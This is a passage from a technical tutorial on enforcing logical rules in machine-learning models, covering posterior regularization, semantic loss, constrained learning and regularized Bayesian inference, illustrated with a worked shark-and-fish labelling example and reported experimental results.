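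A system still has to turn q into labels, and the method can change the answer. Under the hard rule, the most probable output is "shark and fish", at 0.483. But a system that thresholds each label at 0.5 first adds up the rows that contain that label. "Fish" totals 0.483 + 0.207 = 0.690, while "shark" has only 0.483, down from 0.7 in the original model, so the system returns "fish" alone.

Both answers obey the rule. If q is accurate, "shark and fish" is more likely to be completely right (48.3% compared with 20.7%), but "fish" alone gets slightly more individual labels right on average (1.21 out of 2 compared with 1.17). With the limit of 0.1, P(shark) is 0.534, so both methods return "shark and fish".

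Thresholding at 0.5 cannot break a hard "shark implies fish" rule, because q never makes shark more probable than fish. It can break other rules, such as one requiring exactly one of three labels. If q assigns a probability of one third to each of the three permitted outputs and zero to the forbidden ones, no label reaches 0.5, so thresholding returns no labels.

### Satisfied on average, broken in a single case

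The main limitation of posterior regularization is that individual predictions can break a rule that holds in expectation. With the limit of 0.35 in the table, q satisfies the constraint, but its most probable output is still "shark but not fish". With the limit of 0.1, the most probable output obeys the rule, but a system that samples its answer from q breaks it one time in ten.

The gap can widen when one constraint covers a whole collection. The three photographs from the earlier example, with violation probabilities of 0.42, 0.10 and 0.02, already meet a limit of 0.2 on their average. Tightening the limit to 0.1 applies the same penalty, about 0.81, to all three and reduces their violation probabilities to 0.244, 0.047 and 0.009. The average is now 0.1, but the first photograph's violation probability is still more than twice the limit.

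The same gap appears when the rule is that two models should agree. Ganchev and colleagues apply posterior regularization to pairs of models that use different parts of the same input, such as a name and the words around it. The constraint requires both models to give each label the same probability. In the closest distribution that meets this constraint, each label's probability is proportional to √(p₁ × p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' original probabilities for that label. If one model gives "shark" a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.4, both move to about 0.555, but labels drawn independently from the two models would still differ about 49% of the time.

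Even this loose form of agreement can help when labels are scarce. In a noun-phrase-finding task with ten labelled sentences, training two models to agree on unlabelled sentences raised the F1 score from 73.2 to 78.2, but with 1,000 labelled sentences it lowered the score slightly, from 91.6 to 91.1.

Limiting each input's violation probability to zero rules out every forbidden output, but for some rules it makes the projection much harder to compute.

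### Keeping the calculation small

The number of possible outputs grows exponentially with sentence length. If each of 20 words can take any of 17 parts of speech, there are about 4 × 10²⁴ ways to tag the sentence, far too many to list when computing Z(λ). Ganchev and colleagues avoid listing them all by choosing features that break into the same pieces as the model.

Their main example is a hidden Markov model, which multiplies one factor for each word and one for each pair of neighbouring tags. The standard forward–backward algorithm uses this structure to sum over all the taggings one word at a time. For the 20-word sentence, this takes about 20 × 17² ≈ 5,800 steps.

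The number of verbs is also a sum over words, with each word adding one or zero, so the correction exp(−λ·φ) is a product with one factor per word. The factor is e^λ for a word tagged as a verb and 1 for any other word. The projected distribution q is therefore still a hidden Markov model, with larger factors for verbs, and the forward–backward algorithm works on it as before. The same holds for any model that multiplies local factors, provided each constraint feature is a sum over the same local parts.

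Constraining the expected number of verbs does not guarantee that a sentence contains one. Suppose a model gives each word in a two-word sentence a 0.3 probability of being a verb, independently of the other, so the expected number of verbs is 0.6. To raise the expected number to 1, the projection multiplies each word's odds of being a verb by 7/3, which raises both probabilities to 0.5. The words remain independent, and the probability that neither is a verb falls from 0.49 to 0.25, so a quarter of such sentences would still have no verb.

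Requiring a verb in every reading would instead remove the reading with no verb and divide the rest by 0.51. The choices for the two words would then depend on each other, because if the first is not a verb, the second must be. In a longer sentence, the choice for each word would depend on whether a verb appears anywhere else, which an ordinary hidden Markov model does not track. A developer could make the model record whether a verb has appeared so far, but this doubles the number of states, and each further rule of this kind can double it again.

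Other rules are even harder to enforce. In word alignment, a program matches the words of a sentence to the words of its translation. Usually one word matches one word, but summing over all one-to-one matchings is #P-complete, so no known method does it efficiently for long sentences. But limiting each word's expected number of matches to one is easy, because that number is a sum over individual matches.

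Even with these features, the projection takes time because each change to the Lagrange multipliers requires another pass through the model to recompute the expected values. Ganchev and colleagues identify this as the main bottleneck.

### Training on the corrected probabilities

Posterior regularization can also train the model, instead of leaving it fixed, by using a modified version of expectation maximisation (EM), a standard way to learn from data whose labels are missing. Ordinary EM repeatedly uses the current model to compute the probabilities of the missing labels, then refits the model, treating each possible label as a real one weighted by its probability.

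The modified version adds a projection to the first step:

1. Compute p for the unlabelled data with the current parameters θ, and replace it with the closest q in Q.
2. Choose new parameters that maximise E_q[log p_θ(X, Y)], the expected log-probability of the data X together with the labels Y.

With the hard shark rule, the photograph counts in the second step as 0.483 of an example labelled "shark and fish", 0.207 of one labelled "fish" and 0.310 of one labelled "neither". This refitting step is the same as in ordinary EM, so developers can reuse their existing code for it. Hu and Xing describe q as a teacher and the model as its student, a description that also applies to neural networks.

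The loop seeks parameters that maximise:

J(θ) = L(θ) − min KL(q‖p_θ), with the minimum taken over q in Q

Here L(θ) is the log-probability that the model gives to the observed data, and the second term penalises a model whose posterior lies far from the permitted set. Both steps of the loop maximise F(q, θ) = L(θ) − KL(q‖p_θ), the first over q in Q with θ fixed and the second over θ with q fixed. Neither step can lower F, so J never falls from one round to the next. The loop can still stop at a point that is only a local maximum.

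A classifier that predicts labels but does not model the inputs can also learn this way. For such a classifier, L(θ) covers only the labelled examples, so the unlabelled ones affect training only through the constraints. If Q allows only one labelling of the unlabelled data, the method becomes ordinary supervised training on those labels.

After training, a developer can predict with either the model's own distribution, p, or a fresh projection, q. Projecting again can help because a model that learned to follow the rules on its training data may not satisfy them exactly on new data. Ganchev and colleagues found that it usually helped when the rules made sense for the test data.

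They used q for word alignment and for pairs of models that should agree. They used p for two other tasks. In one, the rules depended on English translations that the system would not have at test time. In the other, the rules limited each word to a few parts of speech across a whole collection, and a test collection might have needed a different rule strength.

### Results on translation and grammar

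A rule can change the model itself, as in word alignment. Ordinary training tends to match a rare word to four or five words in the translation, because this raises the probability of the few sentences that contain the rare word and barely lowers the probability of other sentences. Ganchev and colleagues trained models on 100,000 pairs of English and French sentences from Canadian parliamentary records, limiting each word to at most one match in expectation.

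After ordinary training, a source word's translation probabilities had an average entropy of 2.0 to 2.6 bits, depending on the translation direction, which is equivalent to choosing evenly among four to six words. After training with the rule, the average entropy was 0.6 bits, equivalent to about one and a half words. The model had no parameter for one-to-one matching, but its translation probabilities had adjusted to favour it.

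Training with the one-to-one rule improved both precision and recall, and projecting again at prediction time improved them further. Training with the rule without projecting at prediction time worked better than projecting only at prediction time.

In a second experiment, Ganchev and colleagues used noisy evidence to train dependency parsers for Bulgarian and Spanish. A dependency parser links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. They parsed English sentences with an existing program, then used word alignments to copy the links to the Bulgarian and Spanish translations. Some of the copied links were wrong because of parsing or alignment errors, and many words received no link.

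Their single rule required each parse to contain, in expectation, at least 90% of the links carried over from English. For a sentence with ten such links, the expected number had to be at least nine, so the model could give a low or zero probability to a link that fitted the rest of the sentence badly. The comparison system instead completed each set of links into a full parse at random and trained on the result as if it were correct. The table gives the percentage of words linked correctly after training on 10,000 sentences. The discriminative model predicts only the links, while the generative model also models the sentence itself.

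| Language and model | Trained on completed parses | Posterior regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian, discriminative | 63.8 | 66.9 |
| Bulgarian, generative | 66.5 | 67.8 |
| Spanish, discriminative | 67.6 | 70.6 |
| Spanish, generative | 68.2 | 69.5 |

The gains are small but consistent, at about 3 points for one type of model and 1.3 for the other. Each figure comes from a single random sample of training sentences, and the test sentences had at most ten words. Without links from English, the generative model reached at most 55.4% for Bulgarian and 41.7% for Spanish, so most of its improvement came from the English evidence. Using that evidence more softly added about a point.

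### Keeping only the best labelling

Constraint-driven learning is a simpler relative of this loop. Instead of a full distribution, it keeps only the best labelling of each unlabelled example. Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007), in *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, start by training a model on a few labelled texts. They then repeat three steps:

1. Find the best labelling of every unlabelled text, using the model's score minus penalties for broken rules.
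2. Train a new model on those labellings, ignoring the rules.
3. Average the parameters, with a weight of 0.9 on the new model and 0.1 on the original one, so that errors in the new labels do not pull the model too far away.

The method relabels every text in each round, so an early mistake need not last.

Ganchev and colleagues show that this is posterior regularization with q restricted to distributions that put all their probability on one output. For such a distribution, KL(q‖p) is −ln p(y), and the expected value of a feature is its actual value. A hard rule therefore holds in every case, which removes the main limitation of constraining averages.

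The restriction discards uncertainty, so the shark photograph becomes a full example of "shark and fish" instead of 0.483 of one, and the KL divergence rises from 0.545 to −ln 0.28 ≈ 1.27. Finding the best labelling can also be difficult when the rules connect distant words, so Chang and colleagues settled for beam search.

To recover some of the uncertainty, they also tried keeping the 50 best labellings of each text and weighting them equally. This helps when a broken rule has several plausible repairs. For example, if a sequence must consist of ones followed by zeros, 11101000 could become either 11111000 or 11100000. Training on only one of these could teach the model the wrong repair.

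Chang and colleagues tested the method on the citation task, with 1,000 unlabelled citations. The table gives the percentage of words and punctuation marks labelled correctly, averaged over five runs. The results in the last column are based on the 50 best labellings.

| Labelled citations | Rules at prediction | Labelled data only | Self-labelling without rules | Self-labelling with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
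| 5 | no | 55.1 | 63.6 | 71.0 |
| 5 | yes | 66.6 | 72.5 | 77.8 |
| 20 | no | 70.1 | 75.0 | 79.4 |
| 20 | yes | 81.1 | 84.0 | 86.1 |
| 300 | no | 86.1 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| 300 | yes | 92.5 | 93.4 | 93.5 |

With rules in both training and prediction, the model was as accurate with 20 labelled citations as it was with 300 and no rules. Using the rules in training helped most when labels were scarce. When the model also used them at prediction time, training with the rules added 5.3 points with five labelled citations but only 0.1 with 300. Applying the rules at prediction time still added more than 5 points with 300 labelled citations, so much of the benefit did not require retraining the model on rule-corrected labels.

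### Rules as measurements

Posterior regularization and constraint-driven learning both approximate a more general method. Liang, Jordan and Klein (2009), in *Learning From Measurements in Exponential Families*, treat a rule as a noisy measurement of labels that nobody has seen. A measurement adds up some feature over all the examples and allows for an error:

measured value = Σ φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) + noise

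A measurement can be an ordinary label, which gives the output for one example, or the overall share of positive examples. It can also be a rule from experience, such as that the word "bedroom" in a housing advertisement describes the size of the property at least 90% of the time. Because all of these are put in the same form, a developer can combine labels with rules and estimate which new label or rule would be worth its cost.

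Bayesian inference then uses the measurements as evidence. It starts with a prior distribution over the model's parameters and finds the parameters and hidden labels that best explain the measured values. A simple noise model is box noise, which allows any error up to a fixed size and rules out larger errors.

The exact calculation is usually too hard, because a measurement of the total depends on the labels of all the examples together. Liang and colleagues therefore compare the measured value with the expected total instead of averaging the comparison over every possible labelling. This makes the calculation practical, but the requirement then applies to an average rather than to the actual labels.

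The exact calculation and the approximation give different results for the shark photograph. Suppose someone measures the number of violations as 0, with an allowed error of 0.1. The output for one photograph has either 0 or 1 violations, and only 0 is within the allowed error, so the exact calculation gives the forbidden output zero probability, as a hard rule would. The approximation requires only the expected number of violations to be within 0.1 of 0, so it leaves the forbidden output with a probability of 0.1.

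Ganchev and colleagues show how further approximations to this framework lead to the others. Applying the measurement to the model's own expected values gives generalized expectation criteria, which penalise those values directly. Introducing a separate distribution q gives posterior regularization, and reducing q to a single labelling gives constraint-driven learning. A related method, regularized Bayesian inference, constrains the distribution over a model's parameters.

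The methods also differ in what the user must set. In constraint-driven learning, Chang and colleagues chose the penalty for breaking a rule by hand. Liang and colleagues ask the user for the size of the measurement error, and the optimisation finds the corresponding penalty.

### Projecting models that generate text and images

Models that generate text or images have too many possible outputs to list, and their structure offers no shortcut like the forward–backward algorithm. A user can still estimate the projection by reweighting samples. Suppose 100 random outputs for the shark photograph include 42 that break the rule. With λ = 1.87, each of the 42 gets a weight of 0.153, for a total of about 6.4. The 58 permitted outputs each keep a weight of 1, so the forbidden outputs make up about 10% of the total weight.

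Hu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints*, use weights of this kind to train image and text generators. They also show that the projection has the same form as a common type of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to earn a high reward without moving far from its earlier behaviour. The constraint takes the place of the reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the matching result for a reward r and a penalty of τ × KL(π‖π_ref), where π is the new model and π_ref the earlier one. The only optimum is:

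π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp( r(y)/τ ) / Z

With a reward of −1 for breaking the shark rule and τ ≈ 0.53, this is the same distribution as the projection with a limit of 0.1. In reinforcement learning, τ is chosen in advance and determines the violation probability. Posterior regularization instead starts with a limit on that probability and solves for the penalty weight needed to meet it.

Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, apply the idea to models with up to nine billion parameters. They aim to correct how often certain features appear in a model's outputs, for example when a protein model produces particular structures more often than they occur in nature. They look for the model closest to the original in KL divergence whose average feature values match chosen targets. They note that this constrains the distribution as a whole,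 not each sample.

Smith and colleagues tried two ways to train such a model. The first estimates a weight for each constraint from samples of the original model, then uses these weights as a reward. The second penalises the squared distance between the model's averages and the targets, plus a multiple of the KL divergence. In simulations, the second method handled up to 1,000 constraints, while the first had no well-defined solution beyond about 30. The first method can only adjust the probabilities of outputs it has sampled. If every sampled output for the shark photograph were "shark but not fish", no choice of weights could bring the violation probability below 1.

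## Constraints on expected loss

A projection corrects probabilities that a model has already produced. A developer who can change the model's weights can instead put the rule into the training objective, as a penalty or a limit on an expected loss, so that the model itself breaks the rule less often.

The methods differ in what they average the loss over. Most train one model and average how far it breaks the rule over many inputs. Bayesian methods also average over possible models, giving each a probability and constraining their average behavior.

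### Matching known averages

People often know roughly how common each label should be, even when they have few labelled examples. Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, use this knowledge in training. A generalized expectation criterion is a term in the training objective that scores an average of the model's own predictions:

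S( average over inputs x of E_p[G(x, y)] )

Here G measures some property of an output y, E_p is the expected value under the model's probabilities, and S scores the result. In the version that Mann and McCallum tested, called label regularization, the user supplies the expected share of each label, and training maximises:

log-probability of the labelled data − λ × KL(target shares ‖ average predicted shares)

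The KL term needs no labels, so it can cover a large unlabelled collection.

A model can match the average without learning anything useful. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show sharks, 35% show trout and 15% show rays. A model that gives every photograph the probabilities 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15 matches these shares exactly, but its most probable label is always "shark". For tasks with several classes, Mann and McCallum address this by sharpening each prediction before averaging. They raise the probabilities to the tenth power and rescale them. The model's average then becomes about 97% shark, and the KL term rises from 0 to about 2.1.

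With 83,000 unlabelled examples and two labelled ones, label regularization reached 57.1% accuracy on a protein structure task. The same type of model without the extra term reached 56.7% with 100 labelled examples. With 1,000, both reached 65.4%. The target shares came from the true labels of the whole collection, which a real user would not have. However, Mann and McCallum report that the method also tolerates noisy shares.

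The main drawback is the cost of the gradient. In the models that Mann and McCallum used, each weight θₖ multiplies a feature ψₖ of the input and output, and the gradient of an expected value is a covariance:

∂E_p[G]/∂θₖ = E_p[G × ψₖ] − E_p[G] × E_p[ψₖ]

The covariance between ψₖ and G is easy to compute for a single label. For a sentence, ψₖ might depend on the tags of the third and fourth words while G counts verbs anywhere, so the calculation needs the joint probability of those two tags and the tag of every other word. Mann and McCallum's method takes about n × s³ steps for n words and s possible tags, compared with n × s² for ordinary training. With 20 words and 17 tags, that is about 98,000 steps instead of 5,800. They judged this too slow for several language tasks and used a classifier that labels each word separately. Posterior regularization avoids the covariances by fitting the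 model to a separate corrected distribution, but it must compute a projection in every round.

### Penalising forbidden outputs

For a logical rule, the natural target is an average violation of zero. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, apply this target to each input separately. Their semantic loss is:

semantic loss = −ln(total probability of the permitted outputs)

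The formula treats the labels as independent, as in the running example. The permitted outputs for the shark photograph have a total probability of 0.58, so the loss is −ln 0.58 ≈ 0.545. Projecting the photograph's probabilities onto the hard rule gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the original equals this loss, so a network with a lower semantic loss needs a smaller correction.

Xu and colleagues prove that this is the only formula, up to a constant factor, that meets a short list of requirements. For instance, making a rule stricter must never lower the loss, and a rule that fixes a single label must give the usual log loss for that label. As a result, two equivalent wordings of a rule always have the same loss. Soft logic lacks this property. When Xu and colleagues tried it on the rule that exactly one label is true, one wording gave a value of 1 for every prediction, so the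 network could learn nothing from it.

The semantic loss rises by 0.217 per unit of the shark score and falls by 0.290 per unit of the fish score. One gradient step of size 1 on the two scores therefore moves P(shark) from 0.70 to 0.65 and P(fish) from 0.40 to 0.47, which lowers the violation probability from 0.42 to 0.345. The loss falls when the network finds more fish, but it also falls when the network misses more sharks, so training can improve compliance with the rule by making shark detection worse.

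Averaging the losses of individual examples gives a different result from computing one loss on their average violation probability. The three photographs with violation probabilities of 0.42, 0.10 and 0.02 have an average semantic loss of 0.223. A generalized expectation criterion with a target of zero violations gives −ln 0.82 ≈ 0.198 for the same set. Its gradient gives equal weight to a small change in violation probability in any of the three photographs. The semantic loss gives the first photograph about 1.7 times the weight of the third, so training concentrates more on the worst violations.

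Developers add the semantic loss, multiplied by a weight w, to the ordinary training loss. Because it needs no labels, it can help when labels are scarce. Under the rule that exactly one of three labels is true, the probabilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) have a loss of 0.81, while (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has a loss of 0.04, so the penalty pushes the network to give one label a high probability. With 100 labelled images of handwritten digits and many unlabelled ones, the semantic loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. A simpler penalty on uncertain predictions reached 96.3%, so most of the gain came from encouraging confident predictions. When every training image had a label, the semantic loss made almost no difference.

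Xu and colleagues also tested rules that networks find hard to learn from labels alone. In one task, a network marked the edges of the shortest path through a small grid, and the rule required the marked edges to form a path between the right points. In the other, it predicted how a person would rank four types of sushi, and the rule required a valid ranking.

| Task and training | All labels right | Individual labels right | Obeys the rule |
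|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths, ordinary loss | 5.6% | 85.9% | 7.0% |
| Grid paths, with semantic loss | 28.5% | 83.1% | 69.9% |
| Sushi rankings, ordinary loss | 1.0% | 75.8% | 2.7% |
| Sushi rankings, with semantic loss | 13.6% | 72.4% | 55.3% |

The penalty made valid outputs far more common, but it lowered accuracy on individual labels by about three points. Even with the penalty, 30% of the predicted paths and 45% of the rankings broke the rule.

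### Why the permitted probability is hard to compute

A search only has to find the best permitted output, but computing the semantic loss requires the total probability of all permitted outputs. This is manageable for the sushi task, where only 24 of the 65,536 label combinations are valid rankings, but the driving rules in ROAD-R permit about 5 million combinations.

A fast method for computing the permitted probability under every rule is unlikely to exist. If every label has probability 1/2, all combinations are equally probable, so the permitted probability is the number of permitted combinations divided by the total number. A program that could compute this quickly for any rule could also quickly count the solutions of any formula in propositional logic, and so determine whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-hard problem. The general task, in which labels can have different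 probabilities, is called weighted model counting.

Sampling can fail too. If every ROAD-R label had probability 1/2, about one in 440,000 random label combinations would satisfy the rules, so a sample of a few thousand would probably contain none.

Xu and colleagues instead convert the rule into a circuit that adds and multiplies probabilities. The conversion has to avoid counting any output twice. Take "not a shark, or a fish". Simply adding the probabilities of the two parts gives 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, which is too high because it counts "fish but not shark" (0.12) in both. An equivalent wording is "not a shark, or both a shark and a fish". Its two parts cannot be true together, so the sum is correct:

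0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58

The alternatives in every "or" of the circuit must exclude each other, and the parts of every "and" must involve different labels, so that their probabilities multiply. The computer can then find the loss and its gradient in time proportional to the size of the circuit. It builds the circuit once and reuses it for every input.

The difficulty then lies in converting the rule into a circuit. The circuit can stay small when each label interacts with only a few others. For other rules, it can become too large to build, and Xu and colleagues suggest approximating the loss in those cases.

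### Capping the expected violation

A penalty also leaves the developer to choose the weight w, with no direct way to tell how much violation will remain after training. In constrained learning, the developer sets the acceptable level instead. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, write the problem as:

minimise the expected value of ℓ₀, subject to the expected value of ℓᵢ being at most cᵢ for each i

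Here ℓ₀ is the ordinary prediction loss and each ℓᵢ measures violations of a requirement, for example as the probability of breaking a rule. Chamon and Ribeiro's examples include fairness, where a prediction should barely change if the person's gender is changed, and robustness to small changes in an image.

For a single rule, the method combines the two losses into one expression, the Lagrangian:

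L(θ, μ) = average prediction loss + μ × (average violation − c)

The multiplier μ works like the price in Lagrangian relaxation, except that each update follows a round of training:

1. Start with μ = 0.
2. Train the model to lower L with μ held fixed.
3. Measure the average violation on the training data.
4. Replace μ with μ + η × (average violation − c), where η is a step size, or with 0 if the result is negative.
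5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose annotators forgot to add "fish" to 30% of a set of very similar shark photographs. Ordinary training with log loss then teaches a model to give the forbidden output a probability of 0.3. With a cap of 0.1 and a step size of 10, the updates are:

| Multiplier μ | Violation after training | Excess over the cap | Next μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 2.00 |
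| 2.00 | 0.108 | 0.008 | 2.08 |
| 2.08 | 0.105 | 0.005 | 2.13 |
| 2.22 (after many rounds) | 0.100 | 0 | 2.22 |

Meeting the cap raises the log loss on the annotators' labels from 0.61 to 0.76 because some of the labels are wrong. If the labels were right and the rule wrong, the same penalty would bias the model away from the truth.

A developer can also cap the loss on each example, in which case each example has its own multiplier. With a cap of 0.2 on each of the three photographs, the multiplier for the first would rise and the other two would stay at zero.

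**When no weight works.** Sometimes no fixed weight leads to the best model under a cap. Suppose training can produce only three models:

| Model | Prediction loss | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 |

With a cap of 0.2, the best choice is B, but no penalty weight selects it. A penalty with weight w selects A when w is below 2/3 and C when w is above 2/3. At exactly 2/3, A and C both score 0.30 and B scores 0.35, which is worse. The multiplier updates would keep switching between A and C.

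One solution is to choose a model at random for each prediction. Using A two-thirds of the time and C the rest meets the cap exactly, with an average loss of 0.167. Much of the earlier theory relied on randomised models like this. Chamon and Ribeiro instead prove guarantees for a single model, and show that the performance gap depends on how flexible the model class is and how strict the requirements are. A flexible class has many models between A and C, so such gaps are less likely.

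Under standard learning theory, a model's average loss on new inputs will be close to its average on the training data, given enough of that data. For a penalised objective, this guarantee covers only the sum of the prediction loss and the weighted violation. Suppose a model has a prediction loss of 0.40 and a violation of 0.05 in training, with a weight of 1, for a total of 0.45. On new inputs, a prediction loss of 0.30 and a violation of 0.15 would give the same total, so the guarantee would hold even though the violation had tripled.

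Chamon and Ribeiro require separate guarantees for each loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction loss must be within ε of the best possible under the caps, and each average violation must be at most c + ε. They prove that if a class of models is learnable without constraints, it is also learnable with them, from a number of examples proportional to:

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures the flexibility of the class. The formula is the same as for ordinary learning, so constraints do not change how the required number of examples scales. Halving ε still takes four times as many examples.

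This guarantee holds if new inputs come from the same source as the training data and training solves the constrained problem. Chamon and Ribeiro note that the second condition is difficult to meet for neural networks, where even finding weights that satisfy the caps can be hard. Individual predictions can also break the rule even when their guarantee for average constraints holds.

*AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) uses an augmented Lagrangian to try to close the gap between the multiplier method and the constrained problem. This adds a penalty proportional to the square of any excess over the cap. In the three-model example, A exceeds the cap by 0.1, so a penalty with weight α raises its score to 0.10 + 0.01α. B and C meet the cap and incur no penalty. When α is above 15, B has the lowest score, which no ordinary weight could achieve.

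Boero and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best constrained model minimises the augmented Lagrangian even when the problem is not convex. They also bound the violation on new inputs by a sampling error. With m constraints, the bounds hold with probability 1 − (2m + 1)δ, so 95% confidence for the 243 ROAD-R rules would need a δ of about 0.0001. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) studies constrained learning under a different definition of a learnable class of models.

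### Bayes' rule as an optimisation

All these methods produce a single set of weights. Bayesian inference instead uses the data D to update a prior π(M) over possible models M to a posterior p(M|D). A constraint can then apply to the average over all these models.

Zhu, Chen and Xing (2012), in *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs*, start from the fact that Bayes' rule solves an optimisation problem. Among all distributions q over models, the posterior minimises:

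KL(q‖π) − E_q[ln p(D|M)]

The first term keeps q close to the prior, and the second favours models that make the data probable. To see why the minimum is the posterior, combine the terms:

Σ q(M) × ln( q(M) / (π(M) × p(D|M)) ) = KL(q‖p(M|D)) − ln p(D)

The last term does not depend on q, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when q equals the posterior.

For example, suppose two models are equally probable beforehand, and the data have probability 0.03 under Model 1 and 0.01 under Model 2. The posterior gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the objective is −ln 0.02 ≈ 3.91. Keeping the prior would give 4.06, and putting all the probability on Model 1 would give 4.20.

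Once Bayes' rule is in this form, a developer can add constraints to it. Regularized Bayesian inference adds a penalty or limit on expected values E_q[ψ(M)], where ψ measures some property of a model. With a limit on one such value, the solution is:

q(M) = p(M|D) × exp(−λψ(M)) / Z

This has the same form as the projection of output probabilities, but reweights whole models. Suppose Model 1 breaks the shark rule with probability 0.5 and Model 2 with probability 0.1. Given the data, the models have posterior probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so the expected violation is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4. A limit of 0.2 requires λ ≈ 5.5, which reverses the models' probabilities to 0.25 and 0.75.

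If ψ depends only on the model, adding the constraint has the same effect as changing the prior. If ψ also depends on the data, the result may not correspond to Bayes' rule under any prior. Zhu and colleagues see this as added flexibility but warn that the posterior may then fail to converge to the truth as data accumulate.

### Averaged predictions and randomly drawn models

A distribution over models can make predictions by averaging the scores of all the models, or by drawing one model at random and using its score. Constraining the averaged prediction may do little to constrain the prediction of a randomly drawn model.

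Zhu and colleagues' classifiers use the hinge loss. Let y be +1 if a photograph shows a shark and −1 if it does not, and let f_M(x) be the score that model M gives to "shark". The margin is t_M = y × f_M(x), which is positive when the model is right. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − t_M), so a prediction has no loss only if it is right by a margin of at least 1. The two losses to compare are:

- the loss of the averaged prediction, max(0, 1 − E_q[t_M])
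- the expected loss of a randomly drawn model, E_q[max(0, 1 − t_M)]

The expected loss of a random model is always at least as large. For every model, max(0, 1 − t_M) is at least 1 − t_M and at least 0. Averaging both inequalities over q gives:

E_q[max(0, 1 − t_M)] ≥ 1 − E_q[t_M] and E_q[max(0, 1 − t_M)] ≥ 0

The expected loss is therefore at least the larger of the two right-hand sides, which equals the loss of the averaged prediction. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any convex loss.

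The loss of the averaged prediction can be much lower than the expected loss of a randomly drawn model. Suppose two models are equally probable and have margins of 3 and −1. Their average margin is 1, so the averaged prediction has no loss. But the two models have losses of 0 and 2, so a randomly drawn model has an expected loss of 1 and is wrong half the time.

The same thing can happen with the shark rule. Its violation is again a hinge, max(0, P(shark) − P(fish)). If one model gives shark 0.8 and fish 0.2, and another gives shark 0.2 and fish 0.8, their average is 0.5 for both labels, so the average's violation is 0. The first model's violation is 0.6 and the second's is 0, so the expected violation of a model drawn at random is 0.3.

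Zhu and colleagues constrain the averaged score, which their classifiers also use to predict. They chose it partly because an average is easier to compute with. A developer who plans to draw one model at random should limit the expected loss instead, which by this inequality also limits the loss of the averaged prediction.

### Learning which rules to trust

Every method so far takes the rules as given. *Robust RegBayes* (Mei, Zhu and Zhu, 2014) extends regularized Bayesian inference to rules in first-order logic and lets the system select which rules to ignore.

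They apply it to topic models, which sort the words of a document collection into themes. A rule might assign "hotel" to topic 3, or place two words in different topics. For each rule, φ is the share of its groundings that are true, and γ is the share that should be true. The constraint keeps the expected value of φ close to γ.

Since nobody knows γ exactly, several people each give a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly they believe the rule. The model then considers two explanations for each rule. If the rule is reliable, the answers should cluster around γ. If it is unreliable, they could lie anywhere. A hidden variable b is 1 for a reliable rule and 0 for an unreliable one, and the solution multiplies the ordinary posterior by:

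exp( Σ μ × b × (φ − γ) ), summed over the rules

A rule with b = 0 has no effect. The optimisation finds the weights μ, so no expert has to set them. The documents also influence b, so people's agreement alone does not determine whether the model follows a rule.

Mei and colleagues first tested the learned weights without letting the model ignore any rules. They compared the model using these weights with an ordinary topic model and with Fold·all, an earlier system in which experts set the rule weights by hand. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better.

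| Documents | Perplexity: no rules | Perplexity: hand-set weights | Perplexity: learned weights | Rules satisfied (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer newsgroups | 1531 | 1537 | 1463 | 0%, 100%, 97% |
| US House of Representatives | 1206 | 1535 | 1216 | 7%, 67%, 70% |
| Film reviews | 3218 | 3220 | 3176 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Medical abstracts | 940 | 973 | 885 | 60%, 95%, 96% |

The model with learned weights followed the rules about as often as the one with hand-set weights and predicted new text better. On the House documents, its small difference from the model without rules was not statistically significant.

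They then added one doubtful rule to each collection and asked 20 volunteers how much they believed it. For three rules, the average belief was between 0.40 and 0.52. The version that treated every rule as reliable satisfied these three in 39% to 57% of cases, roughly matching the averages, while the version that could ignore rules satisfied them in only 7% to 9%. The fourth rule, which put "human" and "gene" in different topics, had an average belief of 0.72. The version that could ignore rules kept this one and satisfied it in 95% of cases. Ignoring unreliable rules improved perplexity significantly on two collections, from 1467 to 1446 and from 895 to 891, and made no significant difference on the other two.

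A further test used 5,000 hotel reviews to predict each reviewer's rating. One rule assigned adjectives that follow a negation, such as "not", to a separate topic, and volunteers' average belief in it was 0.91. Another rule did the same with all words before a "but", and average belief in it was 0.56. The model estimated a 99% probability that the first rule was reliable and about 0% for the second. It predicted ratings better than the version that had to trust both rules. With seven rules, it also performed about as well as an earlier system that used 15 hand-designed word features.

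Most of the learned topics matched the hotel aspects named in the rules, such as location or rooms, although Mei and colleagues judged this themselves. The selection method treats disagreement among people as a sign that a rule is unreliable, so it could discard a correct rule that only specialists understand.

### Putting rules into the prior of a neural network

A Bayesian neural network keeps a distribution over its weights. People can rarely say which weights are plausible, but they may know which outputs are. Yang, Lorch and colleagues (2020), in *Incorporating Interpretable Output Constraints in Bayesian Neural Networks*, turn statements about outputs into a prior over weights. A user describes a region of inputs and the outputs permitted there. The method then samples inputs x₁, …, x_T from that region and defines:

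prior(w) ∝ ordinary prior(w) × g(output of w at x₁) × … × g(output of w at x_T)

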